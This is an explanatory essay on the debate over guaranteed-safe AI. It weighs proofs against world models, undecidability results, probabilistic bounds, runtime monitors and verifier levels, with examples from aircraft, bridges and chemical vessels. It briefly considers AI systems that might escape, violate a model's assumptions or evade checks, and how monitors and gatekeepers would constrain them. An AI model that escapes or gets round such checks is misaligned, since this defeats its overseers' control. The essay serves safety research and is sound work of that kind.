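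Jeannin and colleagues first checked the 196 billion combinations where the system had not yet given any advice. In about 15 billion of these, its advice failed the safety condition although other advice would have passed. Many of these failures were harmless, because the system would have corrected its advice a few seconds later. After the team allowed for such corrections, between 32 million and 899 million of the 648 billion combinations still failed, depending on the assumed pilot delays and accelerations. Even these may not lead to a collision, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. The team used failures like these to build stress tests, and also found unexpected behaviour in the table and possible improvements.

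Later work has relaxed an assumption and reduced the manual work. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models both pilots as making independent decisions, but it still treats direct verification of the implementation as infeasible, with at least half a trillion cases to check. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the earlier proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a way to generate explicit safe regions automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) addresses another manual step, transferring a safety proof from one form of the model to another. It still describes the original models as safe under assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time.

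The commenter was right that a proof can establish something useful about moving aircraft. ACAS X is also a counterexample to Dickson's broader claim if a guarantee may depend on stated assumptions about pilots and motion. But no one has proved that the deployed system's advice always prevents collisions. Another participant in the thread also read the paper this way, and suggested that an AI could follow verified plans where a reliable model exists and act cautiously elsewhere. The person who replied agreed that this would improve on current practice, and added that every unproven part is a potential vulnerability.

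### Autonomous vehicles

Dickson considers self-driving cars the best test of the approach, because they use a great deal of machine learning, put lives at risk and have attracted heavy investment. Their developers can prove properties of the models in the car, but no car comes with a formal guarantee that it will not crash. He cites work on the layers of uncertainty between such models and real driving conditions by Sanjit Seshia, who later co-authored the guaranteed-safe framework.

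A car's stopping distance illustrates how these layers matter. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second, reacts within half a second and slows by at least 5 metres a second every second once it brakes. It covers at most 10 metres before braking and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it always stops within 50 metres. On ice, the brakes might slow it by only 1 metre a second every second, and it would then need 210 metres. Even on a dry road, the car could hit someone its cameras missed, because the calculation starts only once the car has detected an obstacle.

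Dickson still expects proofs about a car's approximate model of its surroundings to contribute to a wider improvement in safety that could save thousands of lives a year. He and Ammann disagree mainly about whether such a result should be called a "guarantee" and whether it would extend to the AI threats that worry them most.

### Could a bridge obey every rule and still fall?

Dickson's first limitation is that proofs about physical systems will cover at best "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time". Omohundro replied that there are about 5 million bridges, that some have stood for hundreds of years, and that failures are rare enough to make the news. Engineers achieve this with precise design rules, equations, tables of material properties and knowledge of where their models apply. He proposed writing the rules in Lean, so that an AI designing a bridge could supply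 a proof certificate that its design follows them. In his view, just encoding the existing rules would give safety that lasts far longer than Dickson allows.

A commenter objected that bridge design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. The commenter argued that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could still follow modern design principles. Such a designer could search the designs that satisfy the rules for one where the rules no longer ensure safety. The record of well-meaning engineers is therefore poor evidence about designs from an AI that may not be well-meaning.

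Omohundro replied that he had meant the bridge example to rebut only the claim about rough approximations and short periods, and that he should have made this clearer. He said a formal version of today's rules would at least ensure that designers follow them, and would let everyone verify this without relying on an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt. He agreed that current engineering practice probably would not withstand powerful adversaries, and said this was why he and Tegmark want stronger proofs. These proofs would cover every action available to a specified class of adversary, ruling out whole sets of possible attacks at once.

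The commenter's objection holds against the first proposal. A certificate of compliance proves that a design follows the rules, but the rules can be wrong even when everybody is honest. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, because its designers had allowed for steady wind pressure but not for the twisting motion that destroyed it. Omohundro's second proposal would meet the objection in principle, but it needs a model of everything a saboteur could exploit. Existing design rules don't supply one, so the long record of safe bridges can't support this stronger claim.

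He then discussed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and struck one of its piers. Six people died. He asked whether the designers could have protected the piers, and how many other ships an attacker could disable in the same way.

One commenter doubted that anyone could prove the ship would keep its power. Modelling the ship from basic physics would be impossibly hard, and a proof based on a circuit diagram would be trivial, because power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. Another pointed out that a safe design is only the first step. For each of some 60,000 ships, managers must approve the design without removing safety features, builders must follow it, operators must maintain the ship, and nothing too unusual can happen during the ship's lifetime.

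Omohundro conceded that proof cannot prevent physical failures in general. He proposed bounding their probability, limiting the damage with devices such as an anchor that drops automatically, and keeping tamper-proof records of parts and maintenance. These measures could well make ships safer, but much of the benefit would come from the anchor and the records. The bound would depend on data about how often real generators fail.

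### The 1979 case against program proofs

Omohundro explains the small number of verified systems partly by history. Alan Turing proved properties of a program as early as 1949. In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro blames a 1979 paper by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, for setting computer science back "by decades". He quotes the paper's statement that ease of formal verification "should not dominate program language design".

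De Millo, Lipton and Perlis observed that mathematicians rarely trust a theorem just because it has a written proof. Their confidence grows as colleagues read the proof, simplify it, look for mistakes and use the result in their own work. Proofs about programs, they argued, are so long and tedious that hardly anyone will read them, so this process never starts. They added that specifications of real programs are themselves complicated and that real programs keep changing. They concluded that program proofs, however people obtain them, will not build confidence in software the way proofs do in mathematics.

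Proof assistants have since resolved much of the concern about readers. The seL4 proof runs to about 200,000 lines, and users can have Isabelle check it instead of reading it all. Omohundro's argument that proof certificates remove the need to trust an expert also depends on automated checking. The concerns about specifications and change remain stronger. Automated checking can't establish whether the seL4 specification describes what users need, and the kernel's developers have to update the proof whenever they change verified code.

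Formal verification was not generally rejected in the decades after 1979. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published security criteria that required a formally verified design for the highest rating. Researchers developed model checking in the early 1980s, and chip makers adopted formal methods more widely after 1994, when a faulty division circuit in Intel's Pentium processor led the company to set aside $475 million. The 1979 paper may still have discouraged students and funders, but that would be hard to measure.

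When asked about testing in the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro said that software developers seldom use formal methods because testing works fairly well and they can fix errors after release. Hardware makers use them more because correcting a finished chip is expensive.

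## Whether proofs about a world model say anything about the world

The ACAS X proof covers aircraft that keep a constant course and pilots who follow advice within a stated delay, but real aircraft turn and pilots sometimes ignore it. Guaranteed-safe AI (GSAI) has the same problem, because its verifier checks an AI's output against a world model, while any harm happens in the real world.

Proofs follow from rules about symbols, and Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. A proof about a drone therefore applies at best to a "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain" representation of the drone.

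Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data a world model would need. Even with perfect rules, a modeller can't predict anything without entering the present state of the things the rules govern. Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats all involve people, so the modeller would have to measure human bodies and brains in great detail. He cites a Google project that in 2024 finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain. The project took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the map by hand. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

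Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving an output safe relative to a world model leaves open the gap between the model and reality, so "you've just moved it around a bit". In his talk he distinguishes the properties that should always hold, the specification that describes a system, the implementation that carries it out, and reality, and he says formal methods have trouble with the gap between each and the next. The developer still has to convince him that the model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer that researchers spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

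### Accuracy without precision

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts the premise that GSAI guarantees are about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. Omohundro made a similar admission in the discussion of Dickson's essay, where he wrote that people can add any assumption they like to a proof, but a false one can undo every guarantee that depends on it. Both sides therefore agree that the guarantees are relative to a model, but disagree about how much they are worth.

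Ammann begins her defence by distinguishing soundness from completeness. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. She argues that safety depends mainly on soundness. An engineer who wants to show that a lift cable will hold needs to know that the load never exceeds 1,000 kilograms, but doesn't need to know how much each passenger weighs.

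A sound model therefore has to leave some outcomes undetermined. It can use probabilities, a range of possible outcomes with no probabilities attached (nondeterminism), or imprecise probability, which falls between the two and lets the modeller give a range of probabilities or a set of possible distributions. The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows all three, because the world model returns a set of one or more probability distributions for each state and action.

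Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors, and each has at most a 1% chance of failing during a shift. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is at most 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. But the same power cut might disable both. An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related can let the model include every possible relationship. The limit then rises to 1 in 100, but it holds whether or not the sensors share a power supply.

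Existing modelling languages don't handle all these kinds of uncertainty together in the way Ammann wants. The Safeguarded AI programme is paying researchers to develop one that does.

### When a sound bound is useful

Allowing more behaviours can always make a model sound, but if the model allows too many, the resulting bound is vacuous. How the system responds to disturbances partly determines whether a useful bound remains.

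Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which a chemical vessel is above or below its target temperature after t hours. It starts exactly on target, so x(0) = 0, and then follows the rule

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + w,

where w is a disturbance that can take any value between −1 and 1 each hour. The number a describes what happens to an existing deviation. If a is 0.9, the vessel loses a tenth of the deviation to its surroundings every hour. If a is 1.1, the reaction feeds on itself and the deviation grows by a tenth.

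In the worst case, every disturbance pushes in the same direction. The deviation after t hours is then 1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1), which equals (a^t − 1)/(a − 1).

| Hours | Largest deviation if a = 0.9 | Largest deviation if a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 degrees | 16 degrees |
| 50 | 9.9 degrees | 1,160 degrees |
| 100 | just under 10 degrees | 138,000 degrees |

Suppose the safety specification requires the vessel to stay within 20 degrees of its target. With a = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 10 degrees, so a short proof covers the vessel for as long as the model holds. With a = 1.1, the bound is 18.5 degrees after 11 hours and 21.4 after 12, so the proof covers only the first 11 hours. By the fiftieth hour the bound is still correct, because the model allows a deviation that large, but it is too large to be useful.

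Leaving out probabilities also makes the bound looser in the stable case. If the disturbances were independent and every value between −1 and 1 were equally likely, the deviation with a = 0.9 would stay below 3 degrees more than 95% of the time. The 10-degree bound is much higher, but it also covers a week of hot days that all push in the same direction, or a saboteur who pushes as hard as the model allows.

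Engineers can sometimes change a by redesigning the system. If they fit the second vessel with a cooler and heater that cancel 0.2 of the measured deviation each hour, a falls from 1.1 to 0.9 and the 10-degree bound applies. If the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree, the bound rises to 11 degrees. Omohundro has this sort of change in mind when he says that people should design systems so that they can verify them. Engineers can redesign a vessel they control, but not the weather or an opponent.

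### Starting from incomplete measurements

Ammann responds to Dickson's point about data by arguing that a modeller needs complete starting conditions only to make exact predictions. A range of starting values is often enough to prove that a variable stays below some limit.

In the vessel example, whether this works depends on a. Suppose the engineers know only that the temperature starts within 5 degrees of the target. With a = 0.9, the deviation after t hours is at most 10 − 5 × 0.9^t, which is always less than 10, so the old bound still holds. With a = 1.1, the uncertainty about the starting temperature alone grows to about 590 degrees after 50 hours. To keep that uncertainty below one degree after 100 hours, the engineers would have to measure the starting temperature to within 0.00007 degrees. Dickson's objection is weak for the stable vessel but strong for unstable systems like this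 one.

A useful bound may hold even when small differences grow quickly. After a few dozen collisions, nobody can predict where a fast billiard ball will be, because a tiny error in its starting direction grows with every bounce. But a specification that only requires the ball to stay on the table is easy to prove if the cushions are high enough, and the proof needs almost no data about how the ball started.

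Dickson's brain-mapping figures therefore matter for specifications that depend on what a particular person will think or do, but not for the vessel or the water tank.

### Springs in place of rubber

Ammann then argues that a modeller can often describe a system at a coarse level and ignore the finer processes beneath it. Her example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play entirely in a simulation fitted to real data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber on the bat. The developers represented the rubber with three extra springs instead of simulating it in detail, and by Ammann's account the resulting robot was good enough to beat most people.

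The example shows that a simple model can work well in a messy physical setting, but not that such a model can be sound. Ammann acknowledges that the springs have no certified error bound. A table-tennis player can also misjudge some shots and still win, whereas a safety guarantee has to hold in every case it covers.

The framework paper gives a stricter test for what it calls a sound abstraction. Suppose one model of the vessel tracks the temperature at a thousand points in the liquid, and a simpler model tracks only the average. The test compares two calculations that start from the same state of the detailed model. The first runs the detailed model for an hour and then takes the average. The second takes the average first and then runs the simpler model for an hour, which gives a range of possible averages. The simpler model is a sound abstraction of the detailed one if the first result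 falls within that range for every starting state.

Someone could prove this, because both models are mathematical objects. But no such proof can show that the thousand-point model describes the liquid in the vessel correctly, because the liquid isn't defined by axioms. People have to test that by measurement. The word "sound" covers two relations that Ammann's argument needs, one between two models, which a proof can establish, and one between a model and reality, which only evidence can support.

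Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws rank higher still. The top level has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Developers may combine levels in one system, for example using a strict model for its sensors and a looser one for its social surroundings.

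They say engineers can sometimes build an adequate model by hand for a known or controlled environment, as with aircraft controllers. For the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, this may be impossible, and machine learning would have to produce the model. They warn that many learned models make confident but wrong predictions in new situations, where accuracy matters most to a safety case.

### What the laws determine and what anyone can calculate

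If models can be proved sound relative to the laws of physics, it matters how well people know those laws. Omohundro answered Dickson by citing a paper in which the physicist Sean Carroll argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Omohundro limited this claim to energies below about 10^11 electronvolts, roughly ten billion times the energy of a chemical bond, and excluded places such as the surroundings of black holes.

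Dalrymple and colleagues cite Carroll for a similar purpose. They add that the specification should forbid the AI from moving a system outside the conditions where the theories are known to be accurate. They expect producing and verifying such models to involve "immense computational complexity". They suggest building the models in layers, as science describes fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

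One commenter offered to bet at high odds that Carroll's claim is wrong. The commenter argued that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts for turbulence or most manufacturing processes, so a conflict there could go unnoticed. Another commenter sided with Omohundro, citing extremely precise tests of the theory and arguing that physicists usually know what each approximation leaves out and why. For example, they ignore the gravity between molecules when calculating the freezing point of water because they know it is far too weak to matter.

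The sceptic replied that engineers don't really descend through the levels like this. They use one set of simplifications for optical fibres and another for friction, and often just measure the behaviour they care about. They also build in wide margins to suppress effects they can't model. The sceptic wrote that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes under high pressure. The sceptic expected this reliance on measurement at several levels to be "the death of anything like formal verification".

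Omohundro's defender then narrowed the claim, saying that an unlimited computer running the known laws of physics would calculate the right freezing point. Real computers are nowhere near this. The defender estimated that the most fundamental simulations could handle about two protons or neutrons, while an oxygen nucleus contains 16. The defender added that the sceptic was probably right about formal verification.

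Carroll's claim is about what the laws of physics determine, but a verifier needs something that people or machines can calculate. Omohundro may well be right about the physics, but that alone doesn't give anyone a usable model of a virus or a factory, because the laws can determine how something behaves without anyone being able to calculate it.

Omohundro answered the problem of calculation by saying that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. His example was a weight on a frictionless spring. The total energy E, which is mv²/2 + kx²/2 for a mass m moving at speed v on a spring of stiffness k, never changes. The first term can't be negative, so the distance x from the resting position can never exceed the square root of 2E/k. With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight always stays within 20 centimetres of its resting position, and proving this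 doesn't require calculating its path. A commenter thought such simplifications were unlikely for complex minds built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that their detailed behaviour would be hard to predict, but said that people could still constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

Omohundro also conceded much of what the sceptic had said about experiment. He wrote that engineers' models and tables come from a combination of fundamental physics and tests. He named two steps within physics that nobody can yet justify formally: from quantum equations to the statistics of measurements, and from the motion of particles to the statistical theory of heat. Like physicists, he would add both as axioms, while watching for powerful AIs that might find ways to violate them.

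Engineering models can be useful without being derived from particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Improved materials and inspection probably contributed too, but engineers have learned a good deal about real bridges from calculations on idealised beams and cables. The low failure rate they achieved is supported by both theory and experience, and is closer to Dickson's idea of an estimate than to a proof about the world.

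### How wrong the model might be

The framework paper considers the objection that chaotic dynamics may make an accurate world model impossible even in principle. It gives three replies.

First, developers can include their doubts about the model in the guarantee. Suppose they have reason to believe that the model goes wrong with probability at most ε in each step. If they have proved a plan safe relative to the model for n steps, they should believe that it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is 0.001 and each step is an hour, this probability is 99% for ten hours and 37% for a thousand hours.

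This is a reasonable way to state the risk, but developers have to estimate ε from experience because the proof can't supply it. If the model makes no errors in about 3,000 independent hours of observation, they can be 95% confident that ε is at most 0.001. To show by the same method that ε is at most one in a million, they would need about 3 million hours, or more than 340 years on a single machine. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully here, because the final figure depends on an estimate even if the formal part of the argument is perfect.

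The second reply is that an AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably before it can pose a serious danger. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if the world is predictable enough for such plans, it is predictable enough for accurate world models. This does not seem to follow, because an attacker needs only one plan to succeed and can adjust it as events unfold, while a guarantee has to cover in advance everything that an approved output might lead to.

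Finally, they point out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Ammann makes the same argument and adds that people can audit the model and improve it together. She is right that testing relies on assumptions too, such as the assumption that tomorrow's inputs will resemble today's. Explicit assumptions are easier to check. For example, an engineer can record the disturbances to the vessel for a year and see whether any exceeded one degree. But a developer who relies on tests usually claims less, so advocates of guarantees have more to justify.

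In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound, non-vacuous overapproximations are feasible. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the simple models of the vessel and the water tank give useful bounds, as do the safe regions for ACAS X. Those models are sound only if their assumptions hold, but with engineered equipment there are often good grounds for assuming a maximum flow or a minimum braking force.

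His doubt is much harder to answer for open environments. Ammann herself says that the approach suits domains that are scientifically well understood and "not dominated by chaotic dynamics", such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. She considers chatbots a poor fit. Even for the physical systems she has in mind, she admits that today's verified examples are simpler than what GSAI would require and take a great deal of labour to build. She expects AI tools to close much of this gap, but Hatfield-Dodds wants to see a demonstration first.

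### Is monitoring pointless if there is a guarantee?

Ammann's final safeguard is the runtime monitor. For the table-tennis robot, the monitor could detect that real bounces no longer matched the spring model and switch to a backup controller.

Hatfield-Dodds called this an excellent idea in the same comment, but said that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring can still be useful with a guarantee, though, because the guarantee may depend on assumptions about the world. For the chemical vessel, the proof shows that the deviation never exceeds 10 degrees if every disturbance is at most 1 degree. It doesn't show that disturbances really are that small, which a monitor can check every hour by subtracting 0.9 times the previous hour's deviation from the current one.

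Suppose the monitor can trigger emergency cooling and heating that halves any deviation each hour, but the company doesn't want to run it all the time because it interrupts production. If disturbances sometimes reach 10 degrees, a long run of them could push the deviation towards 100 degrees under normal control alone. With the monitor, the deviation is at most 10 degrees when the first large disturbance arrives, so an hour later it is at most 0.9 × 10 + 10 = 19 degrees. The emergency system then takes over. If the deviation starts at 20 degrees or less, it is at most 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 20 degrees an hour later, so the vessel stays within its 20-degree limit.

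The monitor therefore makes the guarantee stronger, because the company now has to assume only that disturbances stay below 10 degrees, rather than below 1. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for autonomous vehicles, where the backup system has a smaller safety specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. They note that just switching off the main controller may not be safe, since a moving car still needs something to steer it.

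Hatfield-Dodds's remark applies to anyone who treats a guarantee as unconditional, and some sentences in the 2023 paper are easy to read that way. But Tegmark and Omohundro's design includes sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's keys. These sensors are a form of monitoring, because they check whether a physical assumption behind the software proofs still holds.

Another commenter, who works on GSAI, described the benefit more modestly, saying that proofs about each component and connection confine the remaining errors to two places: the gap between the model and the world, and the gap between the specification and the world. A monitor can check part of the first gap, but it can't show that the specification requires the right thing.

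Even in the first gap, a monitor helps only if its measurements reveal the failure while there is still time to act. A single disturbance of 12 degrees could take the vessel from 10 to 21 degrees within an hour, before the emergency system started. If the liquid began to give off a poisonous gas at its normal temperature, a monitor that measures only temperature would not detect it.

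## What a proof can establish: decidability, probability and duration

Even with a perfect world model, it would remain unclear what could be proved from it. Some critics argue that verified AI is logically impossible because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Omohundro argues that, as a matter of logic, every system that really is safe can be proved safe. Both arguments start from real theorems, but their conclusions go further than those theorems support.

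### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

He supposes that H exists and uses it to build a second program, D. D takes the text of a program P and runs H to find out whether P would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong about at least one program.

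Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. For example, no checker can always determine whether a program will ever open a certain valve, because such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether P stops on input x, someone could write a new program that simulates P on x and opens the valve when the simulation ends. The new program opens the valve if and only if P stops, so checking it would settle whether P stops.

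Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, and concluded that a complete solution to its safety would have to solve the halting problem. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* that no procedure will ever predict the consequences of all possible code, but people routinely predict some consequences of particular code. Programmers can also write code that is easier to verify, and they could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

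Omohundro gave the same answer in the discussion of Dickson's essay. He wrote that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because he and Tegmark want people to design systems they can verify. The idea is common on the forums. A reply under *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* gives the example of a program that only returns 0, which obviously halts even though the halting problem has no general solution. A commenter in another discussion, *design implement and verify*, observed that Rice's theorem would seem to rule out writing any useful software if programmers didn't develop a program together with their understanding of why it works.

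The design change is often simple. For example, nobody can say in advance how long a program will take to solve some hard search problems, but Omohundro suggests putting a time limit on the search and adding a safe fallback in case the search finds nothing. The program then provably finishes on time, whatever problem it receives.

The gatekeeper applies the same idea to AI. It only checks proofs, so it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. A gatekeeper for programs will inevitably block some safe ones, because a checker that always answered, passed every safe program and blocked every unsafe one would be the valve checker that Rice's theorem rules out.

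How much this limits an AI depends on what the AI is for. A pump controller needs only a few kinds of plan, and engineers can choose ones that are easy to prove safe. A coding assistant that constantly writes and runs new programs is much closer to the machine that Alfonseca and colleagues describe. Its owners would have to require a proof for each program or run the programs where they can do no damage. The undecidability objection therefore shows that guaranteed-safe AI (GSAI) has to give up some generality, but it doesn't defeat the approach.

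### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro claims that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, "there is a formal proof of any safety property which actually holds" for a system. He and Tegmark used the theorem in their 2023 paper to argue that an AI system without a proof must have some weakness.

The theorem uses "model" in the logician's sense, where a model of a set of axioms is any structure in which all the axioms are true. For example, the engineers' axioms for the water tank have one model for each pattern of inflow between 0 and 5 cubic metres an hour. The theorem guarantees a proof only for a statement that is true in every model of the axioms. But "actually holds" means true in the one model the engineers have in mind. A statement that is true in that model but false in another model of the same axioms has no proof.

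This can happen with an ordinary program. ZFC is the standard list of axioms for set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Consider a program that goes through all possible ZFC proofs in order of length and opens a valve if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. It would be easy to write, because the main MetaMath library starts from ZFC and the 300-line checker that Tegmark and Omohundro mention would provide much of the code.

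If ZFC is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from it, the program runs forever and the valve stays shut, so the program is safe. But proving the program safe would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if ZFC is consistent, its consistency can't be proved in ZFC. The program's safety therefore can't be proved in ZFC either.

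This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof only for statements true in every model of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, some of its models have "whole numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other number anyone could reach by counting. In some of these models, the program opens the valve after such a number of steps, though no real computer ever runs for that many.

Choosing better axioms doesn't help in general. Suppose some fixed list of axioms could prove the safety of every program that never opens the valve, and could never prove anything false. To decide whether a program was safe, someone could run it and watch the valve while a second computer searched through all the proofs. Eventually, either the valve would open or the search would find a proof of safety. This procedure would be the impossible checker, so any fixed list of axioms that proves nothing false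 must fail to prove the safety of some safe programs.

Omohundro has discussed the related problem of statements that people believe but haven't proved. His example is cryptography, where many security proofs assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers appears to be one. Nobody has proved that any exist, so cryptographers add the assumption as an axiom. Someone could likewise add the consistency of ZFC as an axiom and immediately prove the search program safe. But the extended system can't prove its own consistency, so it has the same gap.

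Part of his claim still holds. If engineers fail to find a proof because none exists, then their axioms allow a violation in at least one model, which is often worth knowing. For example, if the axioms set no limit on inflow, nobody could prove that the tank won't overflow, because the axioms would allow a storm that overfills it.

The claim is also true of a fully described machine with limited memory that runs without new input. Such a machine must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so a list of its states proves anything true about its behaviour. This is why the commenter in *design implement and verify* could say that Rice's theorem vanishes for programs that fit in the universe. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,408 possible states, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A proof might exist but be far too long to write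 down.

In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro makes a more modest claim, that a complex system without a proof of safety is "very likely to be unsafe". The long record of security holes in unverified software supports this engineering judgement when there are determined attackers, but Gödel's theorem gives it no further support.

### How much longer a formal proof is

Omohundro also has a practical reason to expect proofs for well-made software. As with chips, he expects formalizing the designer's own argument to multiply the work by only a small factor. He bases this on the "de Bruijn factor", the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of its informal version, which he puts at 4 to 10.

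The factor is named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built an early proof checker in the late 1960s. Omohundro's source is a note by the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk, who compared formal versions of mathematical texts with the originals and found a factor of about 4, the bottom of Omohundro's range.

This figure measures length, which is a poor guide to labour. Wiedijk has estimated elsewhere that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about a week. The figure also starts from mathematics that someone has already written out carefully, whereas programmers rarely write down a complete argument that their code is correct, and the one they have in mind may skip the unusual cases where attackers look for weaknesses.

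The seL4 kernel gives a better idea of the work needed to verify software. Its proof has about 23 lines for each line of C code. This ratio compares a proof with a program, so it isn't a de Bruijn factor, but it is closer to what someone planning a verified system needs to know. Omohundro expects AI to do most of this work, in which case the human effort would matter less.

### Zero failures or a bounded probability

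In his essay, Dickson accuses advocates of promising "strong proofs that can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world. He would find their claims much more reasonable if they gave rough estimates of failure rates.

In a comment, Agustin Martinez Suñe called this description inaccurate and unfair. He pointed out that the specification in the 2024 framework can include probabilities of harm, so the framework aims for a quantifiable bound on the chance of failure. He added that it allows several kinds of verifier, including some that produce no formal proof but compute a probability that converges at a known rate.

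Dickson replied by citing a passage from the 2023 paper, where Tegmark and Omohundro write that people who want an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must run only versions that provably obey those requirements. He noted that the paper doesn't mention probability until a list of challenge problems near the end. He granted that the 2024 paper discusses probability at length, but argued that its most interesting goals still need certainty or near certainty. If a machine could produce a bioweapon, he wrote, a guarantee that it does so only 1% of the time would be of little interest, because one failure is a catastrophe and people will try to cause it.

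The charge is fair to the 2023 paper and wrong about the framework, where a failure probability of zero is just one possible result. Dickson's second argument is harder to dismiss, because small probabilities add up. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each use independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses is about 63%. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 uses, the chance of failure per use must be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

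Engineers often can't show that failures are independent, but they can always add the probabilities of failure to get an upper limit on the chance of at least one failure. If each use has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of any failure in a thousand uses is at most 1%, however the failures are related. At 1% per use, the limit reaches 100% after a hundred uses and is uninformative.

If one request in a million is dangerous, someone sending random requests will rarely send it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. A useful bound must therefore hold for the worst request anyone can choose, and use probabilities only for things the attacker doesn't control, such as random hardware faults. World models in the framework allow this because they can list other people's possible actions without assigning probabilities to those actions.

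A secret key illustrates such a bound. Suppose a dam's gates open only on a command that carries a random 128-bit key, and an attacker can only guess the key. An attacker making a billion guesses a second for a hundred years would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of success. Martinez Suñe would point out that this isn't zero, but it is close enough to zero to also fit Dickson's view of what security requires.

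Dickson asked for an AI threat where a much looser guarantee would still be interesting. An AI system that controls a regional power grid might be one. If the grid now has a major blackout every ten years, a proof that the AI has at most a 2% chance of causing one each year would be well worth having. The same bound would be too loose to reassure anyone about an engineered pandemic.

He also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need nearly as much modelling as one with almost 100%, since both require detailed simulations of the AI and its surroundings. That may be true of an AI trying to escape, where a single route missing from the model can invalidate any bound, but it isn't true of every system. In the earlier example with two temperature sensors, engineers who knew nothing about how the failures were related could still prove a limit of 1 in 100, but needed more knowledge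 to prove one of 1 in 10,000.

### Eleven levels of verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 by how much safety they would provide.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, which may be improvised (1), standardised (2) or generated partly at random (3) |
| 4–5 | Varies the inputs automatically to provoke failures, and at level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
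| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever, and at level 7 starts where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. They add that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the small program that checks them.

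A controller with a million equally likely starting states, exactly one of which leads to an accident, illustrates the difference between levels 6 and 9. A level 6 verifier that tries states at random would eventually find the bad one. After 100,000 tries, though, it would still have a 90% chance of having missed it, in which case it would estimate the accident rate as zero. A level 8 verifier could record which states it had tried. After trying 990,000 different states without an accident, it could report a failure probability of at most 1%, because only 10,000 states remain. A level 9 verifier could reason about all the states together and prove that the failure probability is at most one in a million without trying each state.

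Ammann uses a shorter classification in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she says Dickson presents a "false dichotomy" between complete certainty and mere estimates. She describes three kinds of proof:

- A Boolean proof settles whether a statement is true, for example that two subsystems never operate at the same time.
- A proof of a sound bound shows that a probability is no higher than some number.
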